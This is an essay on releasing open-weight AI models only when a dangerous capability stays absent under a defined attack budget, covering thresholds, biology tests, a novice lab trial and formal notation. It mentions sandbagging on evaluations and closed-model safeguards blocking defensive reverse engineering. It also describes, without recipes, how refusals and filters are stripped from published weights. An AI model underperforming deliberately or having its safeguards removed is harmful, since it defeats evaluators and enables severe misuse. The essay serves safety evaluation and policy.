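# Releasing AI models on proof that dangerous capabilities are absent under attack

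## What it means to release a model because a capability is missing

A developer might justify releasing an AI model on the ground that it lacks a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute materially to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or carrying out a network intrusion. Some developers and policymakers want to make this a condition of release, especially for models that anyone can download. They would also require the capability to stay missing when skilled people try to restore it, which makes the condition much harder to meet.

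### Weights, training and release

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow, using billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of technical knowledge in the process. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion weights, and the company pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

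Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples or tasks. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests. It can also add capabilities. Reflection AI spent four weeks on one fine-tuning stage for Beam, using about 10,500 chips and more than 100 million practice attempts, and reported that the model's capabilities were still improving as it added computing power. But most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

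When a developer releases a closed model, as with ChatGPT and Claude, it keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. When it releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights, so anyone can run and modify the model and nobody can recall it. A 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA said that open-weight models bring less well-resourced groups into AI research and reduce a few large developers' control of the market. Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

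### Unable or unwilling

A model may give no useful help with a pathogen because it never learned the material, or because it learned the material and was then fine-tuned to decline. A user who can change the weights can tell these cases apart, but a user who can only type questions may not be able to.

*Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much of that help it will give. In these terms, a safeguard is anything that stops a model from using a capability it still has, such as a trained refusal, a filter on its inputs and outputs, or a team that watches for misuse. A model can be highly capable and still lack effective safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it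 didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the risky tasks the testers set.

Safeguards can be effective on a closed model because they stay in place. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found people using the model in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could take each of these steps only because it ran the model itself.

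Publishing a model's weights undermines filters, refusals and monitoring. Filters are programs separate from the model, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Refusals are trained into the weights, and further training can remove them. The developer can no longer monitor use because it doesn't see the requests.

The developer also cannot undo a mistake after publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because those copies would remain even if OpenAI stopped offering the file. A decision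 to publish weights therefore has to hold up against attacks that people invent after the release, which is hard to establish with tests that end before it.

In 2026 RAND, the US policy research organisation, reported tests of several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that many capable actors could strip their safeguards. She called this "pretty trivial and low-cost", but gave no figure. Financial Times reporters removed the guardrails of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The weakness seems common across developers. Researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tried 21 leading open-weight models and could tamper with every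 one, according to University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

People outside laboratories are also removing refusals from models. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular class of weight edit, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A later search by CBS News returned more than 8,000. These figures count labels on a website, and many entries may be small models or near-duplicates, so they are better evidence of how easy the edit has become than of how much danger it has created.

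Guerra cautioned that getting information out of a model is one small step in a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, and then release it. She added that researchers find it very hard to test how much a model would help through all of these steps. RAND's result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that refusals do not protect an open-weight model from someone who wants to remove them. Researchers would need to measure separately how harmful the model would be without refusals and how hard it is to teach a model something it never knew. A release rule based on missing capabilities depends on that teaching being hard.

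### The absence standard and three other grounds for release

An absence standard allows a developer to publish a model's weights only if a stated capability stays below a stated threshold after every attack within a stated budget. The threshold is the level of performance at or above which the capability counts as present. The attack budget is the money, computing, data, skill, time and tools that an attacker is assumed to have.

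A claim that a capability is missing has to specify the attacker's budget, because an attacker with enough resources can restore or build it. Casper and colleagues observe that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work hard enough. A similar limit applies to missing knowledge, since an attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model from scratch. In principle, a refusal that no attacker had the resources to remove would pass the same test. Guerra called such safeguards the ideal but said it was unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them, which is why interest has turned to keeping the capability out in the first place.

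Developers more often justify a release on other grounds, such as working safeguards. Reflection AI, for instance, reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as released, so they are useful to a business that runs it unmodified. They mean little when an attacker can change the weights.

Low marginal risk is a more serious rival to absence as a reason for release. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. OpenAI relied on this argument in part for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, then found it level with or marginally above the best existing open-weight models on tests of biological risk. OpenAI's second argument was closer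 to an absence standard. The fine-tuned model fell below OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" capability level in the company's risk framework. Thinking Machines, an AI company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, also argued mainly from marginal risk. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concluded, after tests that included removing the refusals, that release was not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

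A marginal-risk rule and an absence standard can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. If several downloadable models can already give substantial help with some attack, a new model with the same ability passes on marginal risk, because it adds little, but fails on absence. A new model that is below the threshold but better than every other downloadable model passes on absence, even though it adds some risk. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next marginal comparison, so a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could make a dangerous capability widely available without any single release appearing to add much risk. But where the capability is already available, defenders of the marginal view can reasonably argue that withholding one more model of equal strength protects very little, because nobody can recall the existing ones. An absence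 standard makes most sense for capabilities that no open-weight model yet has.

One can also accept that a model is dangerous and still argue for releasing it because the benefits outweigh the risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the case for open models that do have chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. The author worries most about much more powerful systems escaping human control, and argues that open weights could reduce that larger risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Someone who accepts this argument could favour releasing a model that fails an absence standard outright. Testing the model would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh different harms.

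### Where closed models face the same question

Theft is the plainest case. Someone who copies the weights of a closed model has, for practical purposes, an open-weight model. They can run it without the filters, remove its refusals and use it where the developer cannot see. If the weights never contained the dangerous capability, the thief does not get it either.

The question also arises, in a milder form, for fine-tuning services, which let customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, places it between ordinary hosted access and open release because customers can push the model further towards misuse than they could by prompting alone, but the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing that tampering works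 used such services. So the provider of a closed model that customers can fine-tune needs some evidence of what the model can do once its refusals are gone, but can reasonably assume a more constrained attacker than a developer that releases the weights can.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a large part of the technology industry defended open weights in an open letter. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies backed it, and a fuller list has more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Reflection but not Anthropic or Thinking Machines.

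The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of weights once they are published and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms and warned against premature restrictions. They pointed out that closed models can also be breached, and can fail in ways that outsiders do not detect. Their main security argument was that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

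When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. This incident supports the view that openness favours defenders, though one case does not establish that it does so overall. It also shows a drawback of the absence standard in cybersecurity, since a model that cannot analyse an attack cannot help the people under attack investigate it. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the capabilities so intertwined that it is unclear whether developers can limit one without the other.

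Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its closed-model business, and he wrote that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning US businesses from using them would do little to prevent misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

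Amodei proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. It would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. In his view, the tests should determine whether open models pose an increased risk and whether developers can mitigate it. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

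This improves the argument, because the claims about attackers and defenders are at least partly empirical. But two people can agree that a developer should test a model and still disagree about how hard the testers must try to break it and which result should stop the release. Current practice does not settle these questions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

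Thinking Machines also calls safe open-weight models public goods and proposes to widen access in stages as evidence comes in. It describes its post as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and promises a more detailed framework later. The questions it leaves open include what evidence should justify each step towards openness, how uncertainty should affect the decision and what should make a developer pause. Neither its post nor Amodei's specifies a threshold or an attack budget.

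## Choosing the capability and the level at which it counts as absent

The threshold has to be set before the attack budget, because testers cannot say how much an attacker needs until they know what level of capability the attacker is trying to reach. "Biological weapons capability" is too vague a target because it ranges from explaining how viruses reproduce to being able to replace a weapons specialist.

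To set a usable threshold, people have to name the harm they want to prevent, the kind of person who might cause it, and the help that person would need from a model. Nobody can test the harm itself, so they also have to choose tasks that stand in for it and the score at which the capability counts as present.

### From a harm to a score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide when a model needs extra protection, goes through these steps for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that speeds up AI research. It begins by defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already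 cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Requiring that a capability be measurable leaves out some serious dangers. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on a secondary list, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and researchers without access to it cannot fully study the risk. A civilian body running an absence standard would have the same problem.

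The choice of actor also affects the test. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* raises concerns both about people with minimal expertise recreating known threats and about highly skilled people building bioweapons. A novice needs a model to explain why an experiment failed, while a specialist may want an idea that nobody has published. A test designed around the novice could therefore miss most of what the model offers the specialist.

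The help has to be counterfactual, meaning it counts only if the person could not have managed without the model. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That includes search engines and textbooks but not today's chatbots, so the threshold does not rise when other companies release stronger models.

OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets in advance. If a model reaches it, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the result alongside other evidence, such as how sound the test was, and can ask for laboratory studies before deciding.

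Some discretion is sensible because any single test may be flawed. But a release rule does little to constrain a developer who can decide, after seeing a score above the threshold, that the test was too easy. One remedy would be to let experts declare a capability present despite low scores, but not absent despite high ones.

### What the current wording leaves to judgment

OpenAI has two levels, High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that open a qualitatively new route. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on that policy, gives the wording of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the wording of CB-2 from the system card (safety report) for Claude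 Opus 4.8.

| Threshold | Who could cause the harm | What the model makes possible | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat | How much help is "meaningful", and how many novices must succeed |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or the model itself with tools and equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | How new and how dangerous the threat must be |
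| Anthropic CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploying it | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists | How fully the model must replace the specialist |
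| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | An attacker using the model to work at scale | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Which targets are "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | The model itself, with tools | Developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carrying out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal | How many systems are "many" |

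The most consequential gap is in OpenAI's High level for biology, which doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable to create a weapon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or 100%. If a million people with a suitable background used the model, 0.01% would mean a hundred more people able to create a weapon. A standard could remove this ambiguity by stating a success rate, but someone would then have to defend the number in public.

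CB-1 has the same problem with the word "significantly", and it gives no baseline year. It covers deploying a weapon as well as making one, so a model that helped a novice produce a pathogen but not spread it might reach OpenAI's High level and fall short of CB-1.

Developers also change the wording of their thresholds. The version log of Anthropic's policy records that the threshold for novel weapons was revised on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The Opus 4.8 system card calls the change a clarification and argues that Anthropic's earlier reasons for judging models to be below the old threshold also hold for the new one. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that Anthropic made this judgment unilaterally and did not redo its earlier analyses. The new wording is more specific and may well be better, but a finding of absence refers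 to the wording in force at the time of testing. Under an absence standard, a developer that changes the wording should therefore either test again or publish an argument that the old result still holds.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added precautions when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened security and paused some of the work. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it deployed the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

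Both companies kept the weights, so they could respond to doubt by adding protection. A developer that publishes the weights does not have that option, so under an absence standard a model has to fail if the developer "cannot rule out" the capability.

The thresholds in the table will probably change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The thresholds also don't bind anyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for open release, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

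### Biology tests and their human baselines

Developers usually test biological capability with sets of questions and compare the model's score with human experts' scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes several of these tests, which OpenAI ran on its own closed models, existing open-weight models and a version of gpt-oss-120b that it had fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology.

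| Test | What the model has to do | Human score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose answers to 350 unpublished questions about laboratory problems | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose answers that people normally learn only from colleagues or at the bench | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (expert consensus) | All above 63%, none above 80% |
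| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Write a correction for a serious error in a published procedure (108 questions) | 42% (median expert); 54% (expert consensus) | All below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Write a correction for a realistic error in an unpublished procedure (156 questions) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All below |

The models did well when they could choose from a list and worse when they had to write the answer themselves. OpenAI considers the written version of ProtocolQA harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice original. That seems right, because a person whose experiment has failed has no list of possible explanations to choose from. TroubleshootingBench also addresses a weakness of tests built on published material, since a model may have seen the procedures in training. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used themselves and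 to introduce errors into them.

The verdict from the tacit-knowledge test depends on the cut-off. Every model did better than an expert at the 80th percentile but worse than the experts' consensus. The capability would therefore count as present in all of the models if the cut-off were the 80th percentile, and absent in all of them if it were the consensus. People need to decide on the cut-off, and their reason for it, before they see the scores.

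Some of the outside experts who reviewed OpenAI's method wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, replying that removing it would leave a major gap. The disagreement mattered because the fine-tuned model's weakness in correcting complex procedures was a large part of the case that it remained below High. The reviewers' concern was reasonable, since a model could do badly on common published procedures and still help with something else. But OpenAI also added a similar test built on unpublished material, and the model scored below the threshold on that test too.

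All four tests measure a model working without a human user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices with access to a model attempted biology benchmarks. The study recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds for the programming tasks. A study like this can show whether novices know how to get useful answers from a model, but it still takes place entirely on a computer.

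### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 76 could use the internet but not AI models, and 77 could use both. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

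The participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers were mainly interested in three: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. They told participants what to achieve but not how, gave them no technical training, and let them try as often as they liked. They registered the main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

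Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

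The chat logs help explain why this early progress rarely led to a finished result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual technique better than text does. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

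The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that if AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

They therefore combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. For the core sequence, the model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the trial, 66 in every thousand novices succeeded with the internet alone. At that rate, about 87 would succeed with AI, with a range from about 46 to 155. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out one that many people would call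 meaningful. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how large an effect has to be to count.

The age of the models also limits what the trial can show. Participants began with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. They also had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Developers have since released much stronger systems. According to *CB Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed CB-1. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Participants also had a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

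### Why low and high scores support different conclusions

If a model cannot help a novice through laboratory work without being able to work out why experiments fail, then a troubleshooting test measures a necessary ability. A model that does very badly on the test, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its best performance, probably cannot give that help. A high score shows only that the model has one of the abilities it needs, and the novice may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on all four tests in the table, yet it was among the models that made so little difference to how many novices finished.

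A laboratory trial, by contrast, gives stronger evidence that a capability is present than that it is absent. If novices with a model succeeded far more often than novices without it, that would be close to direct evidence of the capability. A trial that finds no difference may have had too few participants, or participants who did not know what to ask.

An absence standard should rely first on fairly easy tasks that are necessary for the dangerous capability, and use laboratory trials to check whether those tasks are the right ones. A low score on a necessary task can support release. If the model scores high, it may still lack the capability, but the developer has not shown this and must either find a harder necessary task or withhold the weights.

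This approach would stop developers from releasing many models. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above the human average on the virology questions, including models that anyone could already download. If that average had been the cut-off, none would have passed, although Hong and colleagues found only modest benefits from leading closed models of the same period. Many harmless models would fail too, because general knowledge of biology raises scores on these tests. The approach is therefore easier to defend for pandemic pathogens than for weapons that could kill far fewer people.

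Low scores can mislead as well. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. The model may also have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. And a task assumed to be necessary may not be, for example if a model that knows little biology can look up what it needs on the internet.

In cybersecurity the stand-in can be much closer to the real act, because attacking a practice network takes many of the same skills as attacking a real one. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on five practice networks, and no model in the comparison completed any of the scenarios, even with hints. That was useful evidence of a limit in 2025, but a test on which every model scores zero doesn't measure how close any of them is to success.

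### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold sets a fixed level of capability that no released model may reach. A relative threshold, which is based on the marginal-risk argument, allows release if the new model is no more dangerous, or only slightly more dangerous, than models people can already download.

The baseline for a relative threshold can change during testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity evaluator, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than R1 without fine-tuning. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out, and adding them to the comparison strengthened OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little. The new releases did not make gpt-oss any safer, and they would not have changed the result under an absolute threshold.

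Small increases allowed by a relative rule can add up. In an invented example, a biology test is scored from 0 to 100, with an absolute threshold of 64. The best open-weight model scores 50, and the relative rule lets each new release exceed the best existing model by up to 3 points. Five developers in turn use the full allowance, releasing models that score 53, 56, 59, 62 and 65. All five models pass the relative rule, but together they raise the best open-weight score by 15 points, and the fifth crosses the absolute threshold.

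Allowing no margin would slow this drift, although a workable rule has to make some allowance for measurement error. It would not stop developers outside the rule from raising the baseline. If one of them published a model that scored 70, everyone else could then publish a model that scored 70. Another option is to freeze the baseline at a particular date. If it were frozen at 50, the first release in the example would pass at 53 and the second would fail at 56, so the relative rule would become an absolute threshold just above 53. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 works in much the same way.

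The case for a relative rule is still strong once a dangerous model is publicly available. If people can already download a model that scores 70, withholding a second model with that score takes nothing away from attackers and denies it to researchers and businesses who might prefer it. An absolute threshold would block every such release indefinitely, even if that achieved little.

OpenAI makes a limited concession to this argument in its framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions slow a race to the bottom among closed models. The last condition has no obvious equivalent for open weights, since users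 can remove the developer's safeguards.

Models with equal scores also may not be equally dangerous. The new model may run on a laptop, making it available to more attackers than an existing open-weight model that needs a room full of hardware. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single high-end chip and the smaller gpt-oss-20b to run with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people who could not run the largest open-weight models could use them. Two models with the same average score may also be good at different stages of the work, so an attacker gains by using both. OpenAI found that no single open-weight model consistently did best on its biology tests.

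A standard could combine the two kinds of threshold by applying the absolute one until an open-weight model is known to have crossed it, then allowing other models to match that model. The developer asking for the exception would have to attack the existing model as hard as its own, and show that the existing model reaches the threshold under the same attack budget and at no greater cost to the user. OpenAI did not test models equally in one of its biology comparisons. It fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave its own models web browsing, but did neither for the Chinese models. This probably made the Chinese models look weaker than they were, which made OpenAI's claim about marginal risk harder to support. A developer that tested its own model less thoroughly than its rivals' could make the opposite error and claim that its model only matched a dangerous baseline when it in fact exceeded it.

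## Defining the attacker that the model must withstand

Even with an agreed threshold, two competent teams can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts if one has a weekend and a rented chip and the other has a year and a data centre. "Absent under attack" has no definite meaning until the standard specifies the attack budget in enough detail for both teams to run the same test.

Public proposals tend to describe the attacker loosely. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argued in CTC Sentinel (2026) that developers should try to strip their own models' guardrails before publishing the weights. He called a technology insecure if "a determined individual over a weekend" could remove its protections. This roughly indicates the attacker's effort, but to run a test, a laboratory also needs to know whether the individual is a biologist or a programmer, and how many chips they can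 rent.

### The standard in symbols

No existing standard supplies a notation for this, so the following one is new. M is the model as released, T is the threshold and B is the attack budget. A(B) is the set of all attacks that someone could carry out within B. For any attack a, a(M) is the system the attacker ends up with, including changed weights and added tools or documents, and s is its score on the chosen test. The model meets the standard if

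s(a(M)) < T for every attack a in A(B).

In words, whatever an attacker with budget B does to the model, the result still scores below the threshold.

"Every attack" includes using the model exactly as released, connecting it to a search engine, editing its weights and training it further. It also includes methods within the budget that nobody has invented yet, so no finite set of tests can prove that a model meets the definition. Raising the budget B only adds attacks, so a model that passes may fail at a higher budget, while any model that fails will still fail.

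Taken literally, the definition is too strict. An attacker with enough money could discard M, train a new model from scratch and count that as the attacked system. Every model would then fail, regardless of its capabilities. Every model would also fail if the attacker could download a different model that already exceeded the threshold. A(B) must therefore exclude attacks that would work just as well without M.

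The score also has to measure competence rather than willingness. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the test suite from Waterloo and FAR.AI, counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacked models agreed to harmful requests but may have been unable to give useful help. A test of the dangerous capability itself needs this rule less, because a badly damaged model would score low.

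Recovery cost is the smallest known budget at which some attack reaches the threshold. A successful attack shows that the true cost is no higher than what the attacker spent. A failed attack sets no minimum, since a better method might have worked for less. The known recovery cost of a published model can therefore fall but not rise as people keep trying.

The closest earlier academic definition is in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which also combines a harm threshold with an attacker's training budget. It distinguishes "strong resistance", where no amount of further training takes the model past the threshold, from "weak resistance", where passing it takes more training than the attacker's budget allows. An absence standard requires weak resistance, but to other attacks as well as training. Strong resistance would be preferable, but a developer would have to show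 that no amount of training could teach the model the material.

### What goes into the budget

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, describes an attacker in unusual detail. The table lists the paper's assumptions and methods beside one way a standard could set each part of the attacker's budget.

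| Part of the budget | How a standard could fix it | What OpenAI assumed or used for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A number of training operations, including failed runs | A high budget, for example seven figures in US dollars of chip time |
| Data | Named sources, plus a sum for specialists to write more | An attacker able to collect data in the dangerous field |
| Skill | Named roles and levels of experience | Technical expertise and machine-learning knowledge, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch |
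| Time | Calendar weeks and total staff hours | No stated limit |
| Tools | A list of software and equipment | Strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a web browser and a command terminal |
| Other models | Every model available to download or rent on a stated date | OpenAI's o3, which helped to produce training data |

Researchers report an attacker's computing in units that are hard to compare, although it looks like the easiest part to specify. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing and effort, and warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A count of arithmetic operations is more useful because it can be converted into money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumed $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100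 chip running at 34% of its full speed. At those rates, a billion billion operations cost a little over $3.

The count should include the attacker's failed attempts, because training often goes badly until someone finds the right settings. Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials for each attack on each model. If each trial cost $50, running all 40 would cost $2,000. That is a fair estimate for the first attacker, but anyone who copies the published settings would pay $50. The budget should also include a date or a margin for the future. An attack that is too expensive this year may be affordable in three years, because chip time may become cheaper and training methods more efficient while the weights remain in circulation.

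The cost of data is harder to estimate. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing training data. They considered this reasonable for protein sequences, because most of the relevant data is public, but warned that this may not hold in other fields. Wallace and colleagues thought building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. Casper and colleagues said it is unclear how much the need for data would hold an attacker back.

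A cautious standard could give the testers the documents that the developer removed from the training data. This would overstate the power of an attacker who could not find those documents, but the result would still hold if someone leaked them. The testers also need material that the developer did not use when building its defences. *Immunization* treats this as a separate condition, since a defence may work only against the examples its designers used.

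The attacker's assumed skill should be that of the most capable group that might restore the capability and then share the model, whether out of malice, curiosity or a belief in unrestricted access, rather than that of the person who eventually misuses it. A novice doesn't have to carry out the attack if somebody more capable has already done it and uploaded the result, as already happens with models stripped of their refusals. Even a threshold about helping novices can therefore require testing with an attack budget that no novice has.

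Access to other models has become a substantial part of an attacker's resources because one model can help train another. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to put deliberate errors into laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. An attacker could do something similar with the strongest model available at the time. A published model's dangerous capabilities may therefore become easier to recover when another company releases a better model, even if the published model hasn't changed and nobody has discovered a new attack.

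### Comparison with a model that never learned

If an attacker can restore a capability with little training, the capability may still be in the weights, or it may be missing but easy to teach. Comparing the model with a reference model, a similar one that never learned the capability, helps to tell these cases apart.

The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, who wanted to make a published model so awkward to adapt for harm that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". They proposed two measures of the advantage it gives:

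- With a fixed amount of data, train the published model and a randomly initialised one (a network that has learned nothing) on the same examples, and subtract the second score from the first.
- With a fixed target score, subtract the computing needed to reach it from the published model from the computing needed to reach it from the random one.

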